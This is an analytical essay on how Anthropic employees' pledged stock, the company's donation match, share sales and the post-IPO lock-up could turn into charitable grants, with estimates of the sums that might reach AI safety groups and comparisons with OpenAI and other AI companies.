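A company that gives away its own stock has to record the value as an expense, even though it spends no cash. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this expense was $540 million in 2025 and about $125 million in the first quarter of 2026. The total of about $665 million over 15 months is small compared with the value of the 550 million reserved shares, which are now worth about $46 billion at the IPO price of $83 each.

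The rise in Anthropic's value explains only part of the gap. Even at the $60 billion valuation of early 2025, the reserved shares would have been worth nearly $2 billion, about three times the reported expense. Either Anthropic recorded much of the match before 2025, when its shares were worth even less, or it had not yet recorded most of the expense by the end of March 2026, though both could be partly true. Some employees will also have pledged after March.

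If Anthropic has yet to record most of the expense, it could distort the company's results. Recording all the reserved shares at the IPO price would produce an expense nearly three times Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That is close to a worst case, because the company has already recorded some of the expense. Such an expense would make reported losses much larger, but it would not reduce the cash Anthropic has to pay staff and buy computing power.

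### How much staff have pledged, and at which rate

The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, at a share price of about $95. If about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, the average pledge would be nearly $9 million. Most participants have probably pledged much less, since early employees hold the largest grants. Former employees may also account for some of the total.

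These estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each share pledged, since 53 divided by 23 is 2.3. The average depends on how much of the pledged stock earns the higher rate. If *p* is the fraction that earns three for one, and the rest earns one for one, then:

average match = 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

An average match of 2.3 gives *p* = 0.65, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock gets the higher match. Staff who joined in 2024 or earlier would have pledged about $15 billion, which the company would match with $45 billion. Later hires would have pledged about $8 billion, which the company would match with another $8 billion.

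The weak point in this calculation is the $23 billion estimate of employee pledges. TechCrunch's figure for the match seems to come almost directly from Anthropic's filing, since the 550 million reserved shares are worth about $52 billion at $95 each. Faisal writes that the pledge estimate was based on the same reserve. To estimate pledges from the reserve, TechCrunch must have assumed something about the average match, so the two-thirds may partly reflect that assumption, and other splits would fit the same reserve.

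| Share of pledged stock that earns three for one | Average match | Employee pledges implied by a $53 billion match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | $18 billion |
| Three-quarters | 2.5 | $21 billion |
| Two-thirds | 2.3 | $23 billion |
| Half | 2.0 | $26.5 billion |
| None | 1.0 | $53 billion |

The extreme cases are unlikely because both early and recent hires take part. A figure in the low to mid 20 billions seems reasonable if the reserve covers only the match and not the employees' own shares.

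The split also affects which causes get the money. By TechCrunch's figures, staff who joined in 2024 or earlier would direct about $60 billion of the combined $76 billion. They are probably a minority of current staff, since Anthropic was much smaller then. Their higher match sends more money to the charities they choose, including those chosen by early staff with ties to effective altruism.

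## From restricted shares to grants: share sales, donation rounds and the stock-market listing

Employees of a private AI company can hold valuable shares for years without being able to donate them. They need the company's permission to transfer shares, and whoever receives the shares has to wait for a chance to sell them. Anthropic organised two share sales for its staff before it listed in November 2026, and a lock-up still prevents many of them from selling most of their shares. OpenAI is still private, so its staff can donate shares only when the company lets them.

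### Why private shares are hard to give away

Private companies control who owns their stock. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that any sale or transfer without its board's approval was void and that it would not recognise the new owner, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). It named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge. Some people who thought they had bought Anthropic shares may own nothing. Because a gift is also a transfer, an employee who signed shares over to a charity without approval would probably have given it nothing. Staff reportedly couldn't borrow against their shares, which would have been another way to raise cash for a donation.

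Companies want this control for ordinary reasons. They like to know who their shareholders are, and US law requires a private company with too many shareholders to publish regular financial reports, much as a listed company does.

Private shares are also hard to value. They have no daily price, so a donor who wants a tax deduction for a large gift generally has to pay for an independent appraisal. Estimates can differ widely. In early 2026, investors bought Anthropic stock at a valuation of about $380 billion, while one close observer guessed that the company would have been worth about $600 billion on an open market.

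A charity that receives private shares can't pay its researchers with them. It has to hold them until the company arranges a sale or lists on an exchange, and their value could fall in the meantime. A small research group is also unlikely to have anyone who can handle the paperwork. Some providers of donor-advised funds handle it routinely and can wait for a sale, so donors often send private shares to them first.

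Donating shares takes some trouble, but it can get more money to charity than selling them and donating the cash, because the employee doesn't first pay tax on the sale. An Anthropic employee who gave cash would also miss the company's equity match.

### Anthropic's two sales before it listed

Anthropic bought shares back from its employees in May 2025, although news coverage sometimes describes the tender offer of early 2026 as their first chance to sell. According to McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, at $56.09 a share. The cap affected only people who held more than $10 million of stock.

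The two-year rule excluded most of the staff. Anthropic had about 300 employees at the end of 2023 and more than 800 by the time of the buyback, so fewer than 300 people still at the company could have qualified. Even if all of them had sold the maximum, together they would have received less than $600 million.

The buyback price of $56.09 and the IPO price of $83 aren't comparable, because Anthropic must have split its stock in between, giving each holder many new shares for each old one. A valuation of $61.5 billion at $56.09 a share implies about 1.1 billion shares, while $1.5 trillion at $83 implies about 18 billion. Ignoring dilution, a stake that sold for $2 million in the buyback would have been worth nearly $49 million at the IPO price. An employee who sold in 2025 to donate got money to charities 18 months sooner, but gave far less than the same stake would have raised at the IPO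 price.

The second sale was much larger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was arranging the sale alongside a new funding round. The $350 billion valuation excludes the money raised in that round, while the $380 billion valuation in other reports includes it. Similarly, some accounts of the 2025 buyback use a valuation of $58 billion, which excludes new funding, instead of $61.5 billion, which includes it.

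Staff reportedly sold about $5 billion of shares in the tender offer, with a limit of $10 million per person before tax, which implies at least 500 sellers. The total comes from an informal account that relied partly on private information and may be slightly high. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $14 billion of shares over five years. OpenAI's staff accounted for more than $9 billion of that, which leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic's two sales combined.

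Donor-advised funds could sell much less. Employees reportedly had their funds sell $250 million of Anthropic stock and would have sold more, but either the company or the funds' provider had set a limit. Staff therefore raised about $20 for themselves for every dollar they raised for charity this way. Some will have donated part of their own proceeds, but they would have paid tax first.

This sale also meant that some employee money was ready for grants months before the IPO, since the funds should have had the $250 million in cash by about April 2026. That was a small part of what staff had promised. According to a guess in the same account, donor-advised funds owned only about 1% of the shares intended for them, and the rest were still only pledged.

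### The listing and its lock-up

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised money mainly for the company. Existing holders sold about 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the original sale, or 2.4%, for about $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026, *Anthropic prices initial public offering*). The announcement doesn't name these sellers. Anthropic itself sold all of the further 147 million shares that the banks running the offering had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

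The listing gave every share a public price and ready buyers. The remaining obstacle for donors is the lock-up. The Associated Press reports in *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* (2026) that holders of "substantially" all of Anthropic's stock agreed to a 180-day lock-up, while the co-founders and certain other stockholders agreed to 365 days.

The 180-day lock-up, counted from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, ends on 17 May 2027. Canelakes reports that it could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. Companies usually publish first-quarter results in late April or May, so donors may have to wait only a few weeks less.

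The co-founders' lock-up ends by 18 November 2027 and could end earlier, after the third-quarter results. They can sell some of their shares around the 180-day mark. Their giving pledges are therefore unlikely to produce large gifts of stock before mid-2027, even if they have already chosen recipients.

Many other shares become free before May, however. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the following schedule from the prospectus.

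| When shares become free to sell | Number of shares, up to |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

The first release covered 315 million shares held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. The shares were worth about $26 billion at the IPO price, and their release let some staff sell on the first day of trading. Trading volumes can't show how many did. Staff may have needed cash for tax because, as Wilson notes, employees of private companies can owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it.

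The article doesn't specify who holds the shares in the later releases, which include Class A and Class N stock. According to Anthropic, Class N holders are mainly business partners. Employees may own some of the remaining shares, in which case a few large gifts could arrive during the winter. However, Pollard reports that many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

Shares that employees moved into donor-advised funds before the IPO may not be available for sale any sooner than shares they kept. If nearly all holders agreed to the lock-up, the funds probably did too. An employee could have donated shares in 2025 that the fund still cannot sell.

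Donors have discussed swapping donations to avoid the wait. Someone with cash today would give to charities that an Anthropic employee chooses, and after the lock-up the employee would give a similar amount to charities that the first donor chooses. This would get money to urgent projects months earlier. But courts would probably not enforce the deal, and the donors may later disagree about what counts as a similar amount if the share price has moved. The swap works best between people who know each other and want to fund similar things.

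### OpenAI's sales and its late donation round

OpenAI has let its staff sell shares more often than Anthropic has, but donating shares has been harder. According to Wilson, OpenAI had held at least eight sales in five years by June 2026.

In the largest sale up to that point, in October 2025, more than 600 people sold OpenAI stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. OpenAI capped each person's sales at $30 million, and the roughly 75 people who reached the cap received about a third of the money. Staff have to wait two years before they can sell, so this was the first opportunity for many who had joined around the time of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 or later. Fortune (2025) had reported in August that investment firms including Thrive Capital, SoftBank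 and Dragoneer would buy the shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

A month after that sale, OpenAI told current and former employees that they could give eligible shares to charity. Field (2025) reported the decision on 17 November in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, an article for The Verge. OpenAI had held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. When it let staff sell shares in early 2024, it told them to expect another round soon afterwards, but then postponed it indefinitely. A source told Field that the new round was about 18 months late.

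HR Grapevine's later article, *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity*, wrongly dates the promise to a share sale to SoftBank in late 2024. The Verge corrected this point in its own article, and the early 2024 sale fits better because an 18-month delay ending in November 2025 would have begun around May 2024.

OpenAI was changing its corporate structure during the delay, and finished in October 2025. According to a summary by AllMind, the company said it needed tight control over who owned its shares because it had begun as a nonprofit. That may be a fair reason to postpone gifts during a restructuring, but it is a less convincing reason to block them altogether, since OpenAI let staff sell shares to outside investors over the same period.

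OpenAI gave employees much less time to decide in the donation round than the minimum of 20 business days that the law requires for a tender offer. Its email strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser, which some found difficult in the time available.

Holding the share sale before the donation round also disadvantaged donors. Some had fewer shares left to give because they'd had no notice of the round and had presumably sold in October some of the stock they would otherwise have donated in November. The October price was about $430 a share, and Field's source put the fair market value a month later at about $483. Suppose an engineer sold one share in October to donate the proceeds, and owed 30% of them in tax. She would have had $301 for charity. If she had instead donated the share in November, her gift would have been worth $483 on paper, or 60% more. Her fund would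 still have had to wait for a chance to sell the share, and could have received more or less than $483.

Current and former OpenAI staff had previously worried that the company could take back vested shares from people who broke agreements not to criticise it. This matters for AI safety because some of the people most likely to fund outside scrutiny of OpenAI are former employees who left with doubts about it.

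Field contrasts the round with Anthropic's share match and mentions no equivalent at OpenAI. Without a match, charities receive $1 million when an OpenAI engineer donates $1 million of stock, compared with $4 million when an early Anthropic employee makes the same gift. Field also doesn't report any commitment to regular rounds. Uncertainty about future rounds could reduce giving, because a donor who doesn't know when the next one will come may sell in the next tender offer instead.

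OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Webrazzi. Including earlier sales, its staff have received more than $16 billion. They can donate that money at any time, though in cash and after tax. OpenAI filed draft papers for an IPO in June 2026. If it lists, its employees will no longer depend on donation rounds, though they will probably have a lock-up of their own.

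### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's staff can donate their shares most easily, because Alphabet already trades on the stock market. Once a researcher's shares vest, she can usually transfer them to a donor-advised fund within days. She doesn't need Google's consent, although, as at other listed companies, she may not be allowed to trade around the time of financial results.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Wilson reports that SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq a few months later, at $135 each. Staff who received SpaceX shares in the merger now own publicly traded stock. Lock-ups, which restrict share sales after a listing, typically last 90 or 180 days, so a lock-up of the usual length would end by about mid-December 2026.

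### From pledge to grant

An Anthropic employee's gift goes through the steps below. Some can overlap or happen in a different order, and a delay at any step means the charity gets the money later.

| Step | When it can happen | What can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| She pledges shares | While she works at Anthropic | She may change her mind if the pledge isn't binding |
| The shares vest | In instalments, commonly over four years | She may leave before they vest |
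| She transfers them to a donor-advised fund | Before the IPO with the company's consent, but for most shares from spring 2027 | The lock-up, or slow paperwork at the company or the fund |
| Anthropic adds its match | After she donates, under the terms of the plan | The gift may not meet the plan's conditions |
| The fund sells the shares | Once the lock-up no longer covers them | The fund may sell slowly or wait for a better price |
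| She recommends a grant | Any time after the fund has cash | She has no deadline |
| The fund pays the charity | Usually days or weeks later | The fund may reject the grant, or the charity may refuse the money |

Anthropic's lock-up has a final date, but donors have no deadline for recommending grants afterward because donor-advised funds aren't required to pay out money each year. An engineer who transfers her shares in May 2027 could recommend her first grant in June 2027 or in 2035.

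How quickly she makes grants greatly affects when charities receive the money. Suppose her fund sells the shares for $8 million and the account earns nothing. If she grants 20% of the balance each year, charities will have received about half of the money after three years. If she grants 5% a year, that will take more than 13 years. If the account instead grew by slightly more than 5% a year while she granted 5%, the balance would never fall.

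Providers often have their own rules for inactive accounts, but these typically require only a small grant every few years. A provider that charges a percentage of the balance also earns more when donors delay grants.

Donors have sensible reasons to go slowly. Many of Anthropic's staff will be deciding how to donate millions of dollars for the first time while working long hours at a fast-growing company. Choosing well takes research, and a group with a budget of $2 million may not be able to use $20 million well all at once. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't follow automatically from having the money.

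The case for giving quickly is stronger in AI safety than in most causes. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years has strong reason to prefer that a research group can hire in 2027 rather than 2032. Kaufman and Wise drew on their savings in 2025 partly for this reason, although they had far less to give. A donor who shares that view but hasn't had time to study the field could let a pooled fund or an adviser choose the recipients, and the money could then leave her account within weeks.

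Donor-advised funds raised $250 million in Anthropic's tender offer. Unless the donors or the charities disclose it, outsiders can't tell how much of that money has left the funds, so they can't use it as an early test of how quickly Anthropic's staff make grants. Providers don't have to report publicly on each donor's account, and their tax filings list grants without showing whose account paid for them.

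## How much of the pledged money could reach AI safety

If Anthropic's employees keep their pledges and the share price holds, they will have roughly $66 billion to give away, including the company's match. AI safety groups might receive anything from under $200 million to more than $6 billion of that in the first full year of grants. The range is wide mostly because nobody has published a survey of which causes these donors prefer. Much larger totals also circulate, but they include stock that doesn't belong to the employees.

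### Three pools of stock

Anthropic's staff, its co-founders and the company itself have each promised shares to good causes, and news reports often add these together.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 (IPO price) | Value at $87.64 (close on 23 November) | Value at $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges and the match | about 800 million | $66 billion | $70 billion | $76 billion |
| Co-founders' promise | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |
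| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $74 billion | $80 billion |

Only the employees' pool is employee giving in the strict sense. Its share count follows from TechCrunch's estimates of the pledges and the match.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to give away 80% of them. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion in late October, using the price from the company's latest private funding round. Less than a month later, the same pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

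The founders can revoke the promise, and they haven't announced recipients or dates. They could at least give the shares away without losing control of Anthropic. As Sataua explains, a co-founder keeps a say over the special voting share while holding just 2% of the Class A shares they had at the IPO.

The few public hints about the founders' causes mostly suggest causes other than AI safety. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei described the pledge as a response to the danger of extreme wealth concentration. Daniela Amodei has served on the board of GiveWell. According to Pollard, the US Treasury secretary said after the IPO that at least one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

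One sceptic offered a bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. The founders' long lock-up makes that quite likely even if he intends to keep his promise, so the result will be weak evidence of his intentions.

*Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Public Benefit Fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity. This lets Anthropic switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says it keeps its own AI safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. AI safety groups could still receive grants from the fund, but nothing Anthropic has announced suggests they are a priority.

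The fund may grow, because Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share and would be worth around $42 billion. Anthropic has set no timetable for spending the fund's money. Faisal calls a $200 million study of AI and jobs the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic said when it announced the fund that this money was already committed.

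### What goes into the main estimates

A member of the effective altruism forum made the early 2025 estimate of staff giving, starting from Anthropic's expected valuation of $60 billion:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

The 0.3 is the fraction of the company that founders and employees owned, and the 0.5 is the fraction of their stock that had vested. The forecaster assumed that a fifth of these people would donate a fifth of their equity over four years. The total would be $180 million a year with a one-for-one match or $360 million with a three-for-one match.

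The forecast came to $360 million over the four years, before matching. TechCrunch's figure for staff pledges is about 64 times larger. Anthropic's value has risen 25-fold since the forecast, and about half of the staff take part, where the forecaster assumed a fifth. Together, these two changes account for a factor of 62.5. The close fit is partly luck, since the forecaster counted the founders' shares and TechCrunch's figure doesn't include them. Pledges also aren't yet gifts. Most of the error seems to come from the share price, which nobody could have been expected to foresee.

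Another forum member tried to isolate employees with ties to effective altruism, using numbers the writer called random. The estimate assumed that these employees would own at most $20 billion, that three-quarters of them would follow through, and that they would give away half of their wealth over 20 years. That makes $375 million a year, or about $500 million with interest. A reply called these numbers far too high, but TechCrunch's later pledge estimate implies higher ones. The annual figure is also low largely because the giving is spread over 20 years. The same sum given over five years would be $1.5 billion a year before interest.

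The informal account of Anthropic's 2026 tender offer also includes an estimate of future giving, made that March. The writer assumed the company would be worth $1 trillion and put the relevant share at 10%, or $100 billion. From this the writer inferred that most of the wealth of "longtermist" donors, who put the long-run future first and often fund AI safety, was in Anthropic stock. A figure that large almost certainly includes the founders' shares, because the employees' pledges and match come to less than 5% of the company. The writer made clear that the inputs were quick guesses. The prediction that large gifts would begin three to nine months after an IPO looks better supported, because the lock-up for most staff ends six months after it.

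The best-known estimate covers far more than Anthropic's employees. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three sources of money.

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake, at $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Scaled up from $20–40 billion at a $350 billion valuation | $60 billion |

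The total is about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that the owners would want to spend 10% of it, or $37 billion, a year. Only $6 billion of the $37 billion would come from employees.

The 13% figure for the founders' stake now looks too high. Their 1.69 billion shares are about 10% of Anthropic, which would lower the estimate for the founders to $72 billion at the same valuation. Ransohoff called the $60 billion estimate for employees conservative, but it would have grown to $100 billion by the IPO if it had risen with the company's value, and the pledges and match were worth only $66 billion by then. But the share reserve behind the $66 billion covers only pledges made before 30 September 2026, and staff may have pledged more since.

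Ransohoff described the $37 billion as intended spending and gave $100 billion as an upper figure if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. A later forum post, *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (June 2026), gives about $50 billion a year as a fairly conservative estimate, though Ransohoff's own conservative figure was $37 billion.

On the day Anthropic began trading, TechCrunch published a total of $156 billion, which excludes the founders and OpenAI. Slightly more than half of it, $80 billion, is the company's own Public Benefit Fund. Employees' pledges make up $23 billion and the match $53 billion. Canelakes repeated the calculation four days later, when the share price had fallen to $87.64, and got $144 billion. At the IPO price, the total would be $136 billion.

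Canelakes and Faisal both compare the $144 billion total with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. The total would be roughly a quarter of that amount, but donors will spend it over many years. If they gave away $14.4 billion a year, a tenth of the total, they would add about 2% to American giving.

### Which causes the staff favour

Nobody has published a survey of where Anthropic's staff want their money to go, so the evidence is indirect.

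Some evidence suggests that employees may give to AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has written that many of his colleagues are part of the AI safety community socially. He thinks they could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review AI companies. Transformer found that by March 2026 employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. These donations show interest in AI policy, but the number of donors is unknown and the total is tiny compared with the pledges. Donors also have to use their own cash for these contributions, because donor-advised funds can't give to political campaigns.

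Global health may receive as much of the pledged money as AI safety, or more. Effective altruists have long given to GiveWell's recommended charities, which provide malaria medicines, bed nets and vaccines. Donors with little time can give to these charities without much research. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026 and said it expected considerably more future funding for such work.

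Animal welfare groups also hope for some of the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare. Shorb told Pollard about being in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes. This is weak evidence of what the donors will do, because people who run charities have reason to sound hopeful.

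If half of Anthropic's workforce takes part, that is about 2,650 people, and many of them may give to schools, hospitals or religious groups, as other Americans do. But the early staff, who will direct most of the money, are the most likely to care about AI risk.

### From pledges to yearly grants

A rough calculation of what AI safety groups might receive needs only four quantities:

pledged value × share transferred × share granted per year × share going to AI safety

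The pledged value here is $66 billion, the employees' pledges and match at the IPO price. The other three inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged value, with match | $66 billion | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Share transferred to donor-advised funds | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of that granted in a year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of grants going to AI safety | 10% | 30% | 50% |
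| AI safety grants in a year | $165 million | $1.6 billion | $6.3 billion |

Most employees will probably transfer most of what they pledged. They lose a generous match if they don't, and people who follow the programme say some have signed binding agreements. The low case allows for people who leave, change their minds or fail to meet the plan's conditions. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend at first toward "modest giving or inaction", though he expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually.

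The pace of grants is harder to guess. Ransohoff reports that foundations pay out an average of 5–9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. The average for donor-advised funds may be a poor guide to how quickly people with demanding jobs will give from accounts that suddenly hold millions of dollars. Adam Nash, chief executive of the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. Nash has a commercial interest in attracting these donors, but people who believe AI will soon change everything do have a good reason to give quickly.

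The share of pledged money that would go to AI safety is the part of the estimate with the least evidence. A 10% share assumes a broad group of employees for whom AI safety is one interest among many, while a 50% share assumes that early staff worried about AI dominate the giving.

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and is forecast to give $1 billion in 2026. The low case is less than half the 2025 amount. The middle case is about 1.6 times the 2026 forecast, and the high case is more than six times that forecast.

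The low and high cases each shift three inputs in the same direction, so the outcome is more likely to fall between them. To match Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, AI safety groups would need to receive about 1.5% of the $66 billion each year. If staff transferred 80% of their pledges and granted a tenth of that each year, 19% of their grants would have to go to AI safety to reach $1 billion. That share doesn't seem hard to reach, given who the early employees are, but it isn't assured.

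None of this is likely to appear in a full year's figures before 2028, because most of the shares stay locked up until spring 2027. In the high case, annual grants to AI safety would also shrink quickly, falling to $2.6 billion by the fifth year if donors paid out a fifth of the balance each year and the investments didn't grow.

The founders' pledge could change the estimate more than any of these assumptions. Applying the middle-case percentages to it would add about $2.7 billion a year.

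### Kaufman's case for giving early

Other donors were responding to the expectation of this money well before the IPO. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman explained why he was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

Suppose a donor has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If she gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 now adds 9% to this year's funding, while holding it until next year adds only 1% to that year's.

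Kaufman thought early money would help most where it prepared a group to use later money well, because he had learned from running a project that growth takes time. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, its IPO might come late, or its staff might fund other things.

Some people who replied doubted that the money would arrive as expected. One pointed out that few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall, and that many find reasons to keep what they once meant to donate. Another said they would spread donations from such a windfall over several years to make full use of tax deductions. Both points suggest that next year's $10 million could take much longer to arrive.

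Another commenter examined the tenfold increase. Funders connected with effective altruism were giving around $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise across the board would mean $9 billion a year, or 3% of Anthropic's reported $300 billion valuation. The same commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell could also anticipate the money, which seems to me the hardest problem for Kaufman's argument.

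 If they were already moving their own grants forward, they would have used up much of the advantage of giving early.

As a partial check, Manifund's figures show AI safety funding rising a little more than threefold, from roughly $566 million in 2025 to a forecast $1.85 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, Kaufman's $100,000 would have added 9% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. He was right that money would soon be less scarce, although most of the increase came from established funders, not Anthropic's staff.

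The argument for giving early is weaker for someone deciding in December 2026. Adding the middle case to the 2026 total would not quite double the field's funding, and the same $100,000 would add 9% now and about 5% later. That growth is an average, and a small group that wealthy donors are about to discover could still see a tenfold rise. Groups that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund, or can't fund from a donor-advised fund, may see no rise at all, so the expected money gives their supporters no reason to hurry.

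One reply to Kaufman argued that cuts in American and European aid had left effective global health programmes short of money, and that this shortfall might matter more than anything Anthropic's staff did.

The value of early money also affects donation swaps between people with cash and employees waiting for the lock-up to end. If both think early money is worth three times as much as later money, the one with cash has no reason to trade dollar for dollar. A swap makes more sense when their causes differ. Suppose a donor to malaria charities thinks a dollar does about as much good this year or next. She could give $100,000 now to an AI safety group the employee chooses, and the employee could give $200,000 to malaria charities next summer. Each would consider this better than giving separately, provided the employee kept the bargain.

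### How fast AI safety groups can grow

Even willing donors may struggle to spend this much on AI safety. If a researcher costs a charity $200,000 a year, the middle case would pay for about 8,000 people, 1.5 times Anthropic's workforce. Some of the money could go to computing power, which would require fewer staff, but most AI safety groups are small. A group that starts with $2 million and doubles every year takes three years to reach $16 million, and about half of its staff are new throughout that time.

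Ransohoff sees the same problem across philanthropy. Existing American charities could easily absorb another $50 billion a year, but these donors may not find $50 billion of projects that appeal to them, and they won't spend the money if they don't. That sum would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* likewise predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it, and notes that the technology industry has a mixed record with windfalls.

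A critic of Ransohoff's essay answered that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, most with budgets under $500,000, and that $50 billion would fund 200,000 grants of $250,000. This is a fair point about philanthropy in general, but it doesn't help much with AI safety because hardly any of those charities work on it.

Other causes can grow more easily. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, mainly needs recipients to have mobile phones. Pollard reports that it has spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for phones costing about $15. If good AI safety projects run short, donors who care about several causes may well send the rest of their money to groups like GiveDirectly. AI safety's share would then fall for reasons unrelated to donors' priorities.

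More people who can judge projects would help. In a May 2026 recruiting post, Coefficient Giving's staff argued that AI safety is badly short of grantmakers, and one reply to Kaufman suggested expanding the teams that run pooled funds before the new money arrives.

Charities have an incentive to approach the donors themselves. A forum post titled *incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that every group may end up pitching to Anthropic's staff directly, and that some may distort the facts slightly to raise more. A few thousand busy employees can't assess hundreds of pitches, so they may come to distrust all of them or give to whichever groups they already know.

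## Concentration in the San Francisco Bay Area and how donors choose

Where an employee lives affects which groups she already knows. Most of the people with a lot of AI stock to give away probably live around San Francisco, and many AI safety groups work there too. An Anthropic engineer may hear about a three-person project in Berkeley from a housemate and never come across an equally good one in Nairobi.

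### Where the donors and the groups are

Nobody has published a count of AI safety donors by location. The next best evidence is where AI companies have offices and where effective altruists live, and the two suggest quite different distributions of donors.

Anthropic gave a San Francisco address for its executive offices when it filed for its IPO. OpenAI also has its headquarters in the city, and Google and Meta have theirs further south in the Bay Area. Most of Anthropic's staff work in San Francisco, according to *Anthropic offices* by Komo, a web directory. Komo is a weak source, but the leases it lists fit the claim. In January 2026 Anthropic rented an entire 25-storey tower in San Francisco and plans to move in in 2027. Google DeepMind, the main exception among AI companies, has its headquarters in London.

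A small number of people also hold much of the wealth. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO created more centimillionaires (people worth at least $100 million) than live in Los Angeles, London or Paris.

Effective altruists are much more spread out. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 5.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, compared with 6.7% in London, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most lived outside the major hubs. The Bay Area's share was higher in early rounds, though Elsey and Moss warn that such changes may only reflect how hard local organisers promoted the survey.

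The survey is a poor guide to where the money is because it probably included few Bay Area residents who were earning to give. About 1,850 people answered Rethink Priorities' questions about causes in that round. If about as many gave their location, roughly 105 of them lived in the Bay Area. If 15% of those were earning to give, as in the whole sample, that makes about 16 people.

It also counts people rather than dollars. If 100 engineers outside the Bay Area each give $10,000, and one early Anthropic employee in San Francisco directs $8 million, including her match, the Bay Area has 1% of the donors and 89% of the money. Donors who give from salary could live almost anywhere (Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise live near Boston), but their gifts are small compared with a block of Anthropic stock.

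Many of the groups that might receive the money are across the bay in Berkeley, including Redwood Research, METR, the research group FAR AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco. But BlueDot Impact and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users, started in London, and groups that work on US policy need people in Washington. Washington's share of survey respondents has been rising, perhaps because more effective altruists now work on policy.

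### What a donor learns from living nearby

A researcher who leaves her job to start a project may have no published results or legal entity for a stranger to check. A stranger can't tell from her plan whether she finishes what she starts, but someone who has shared an office with her can. A donor who trusts that person may be willing to give money the same week.

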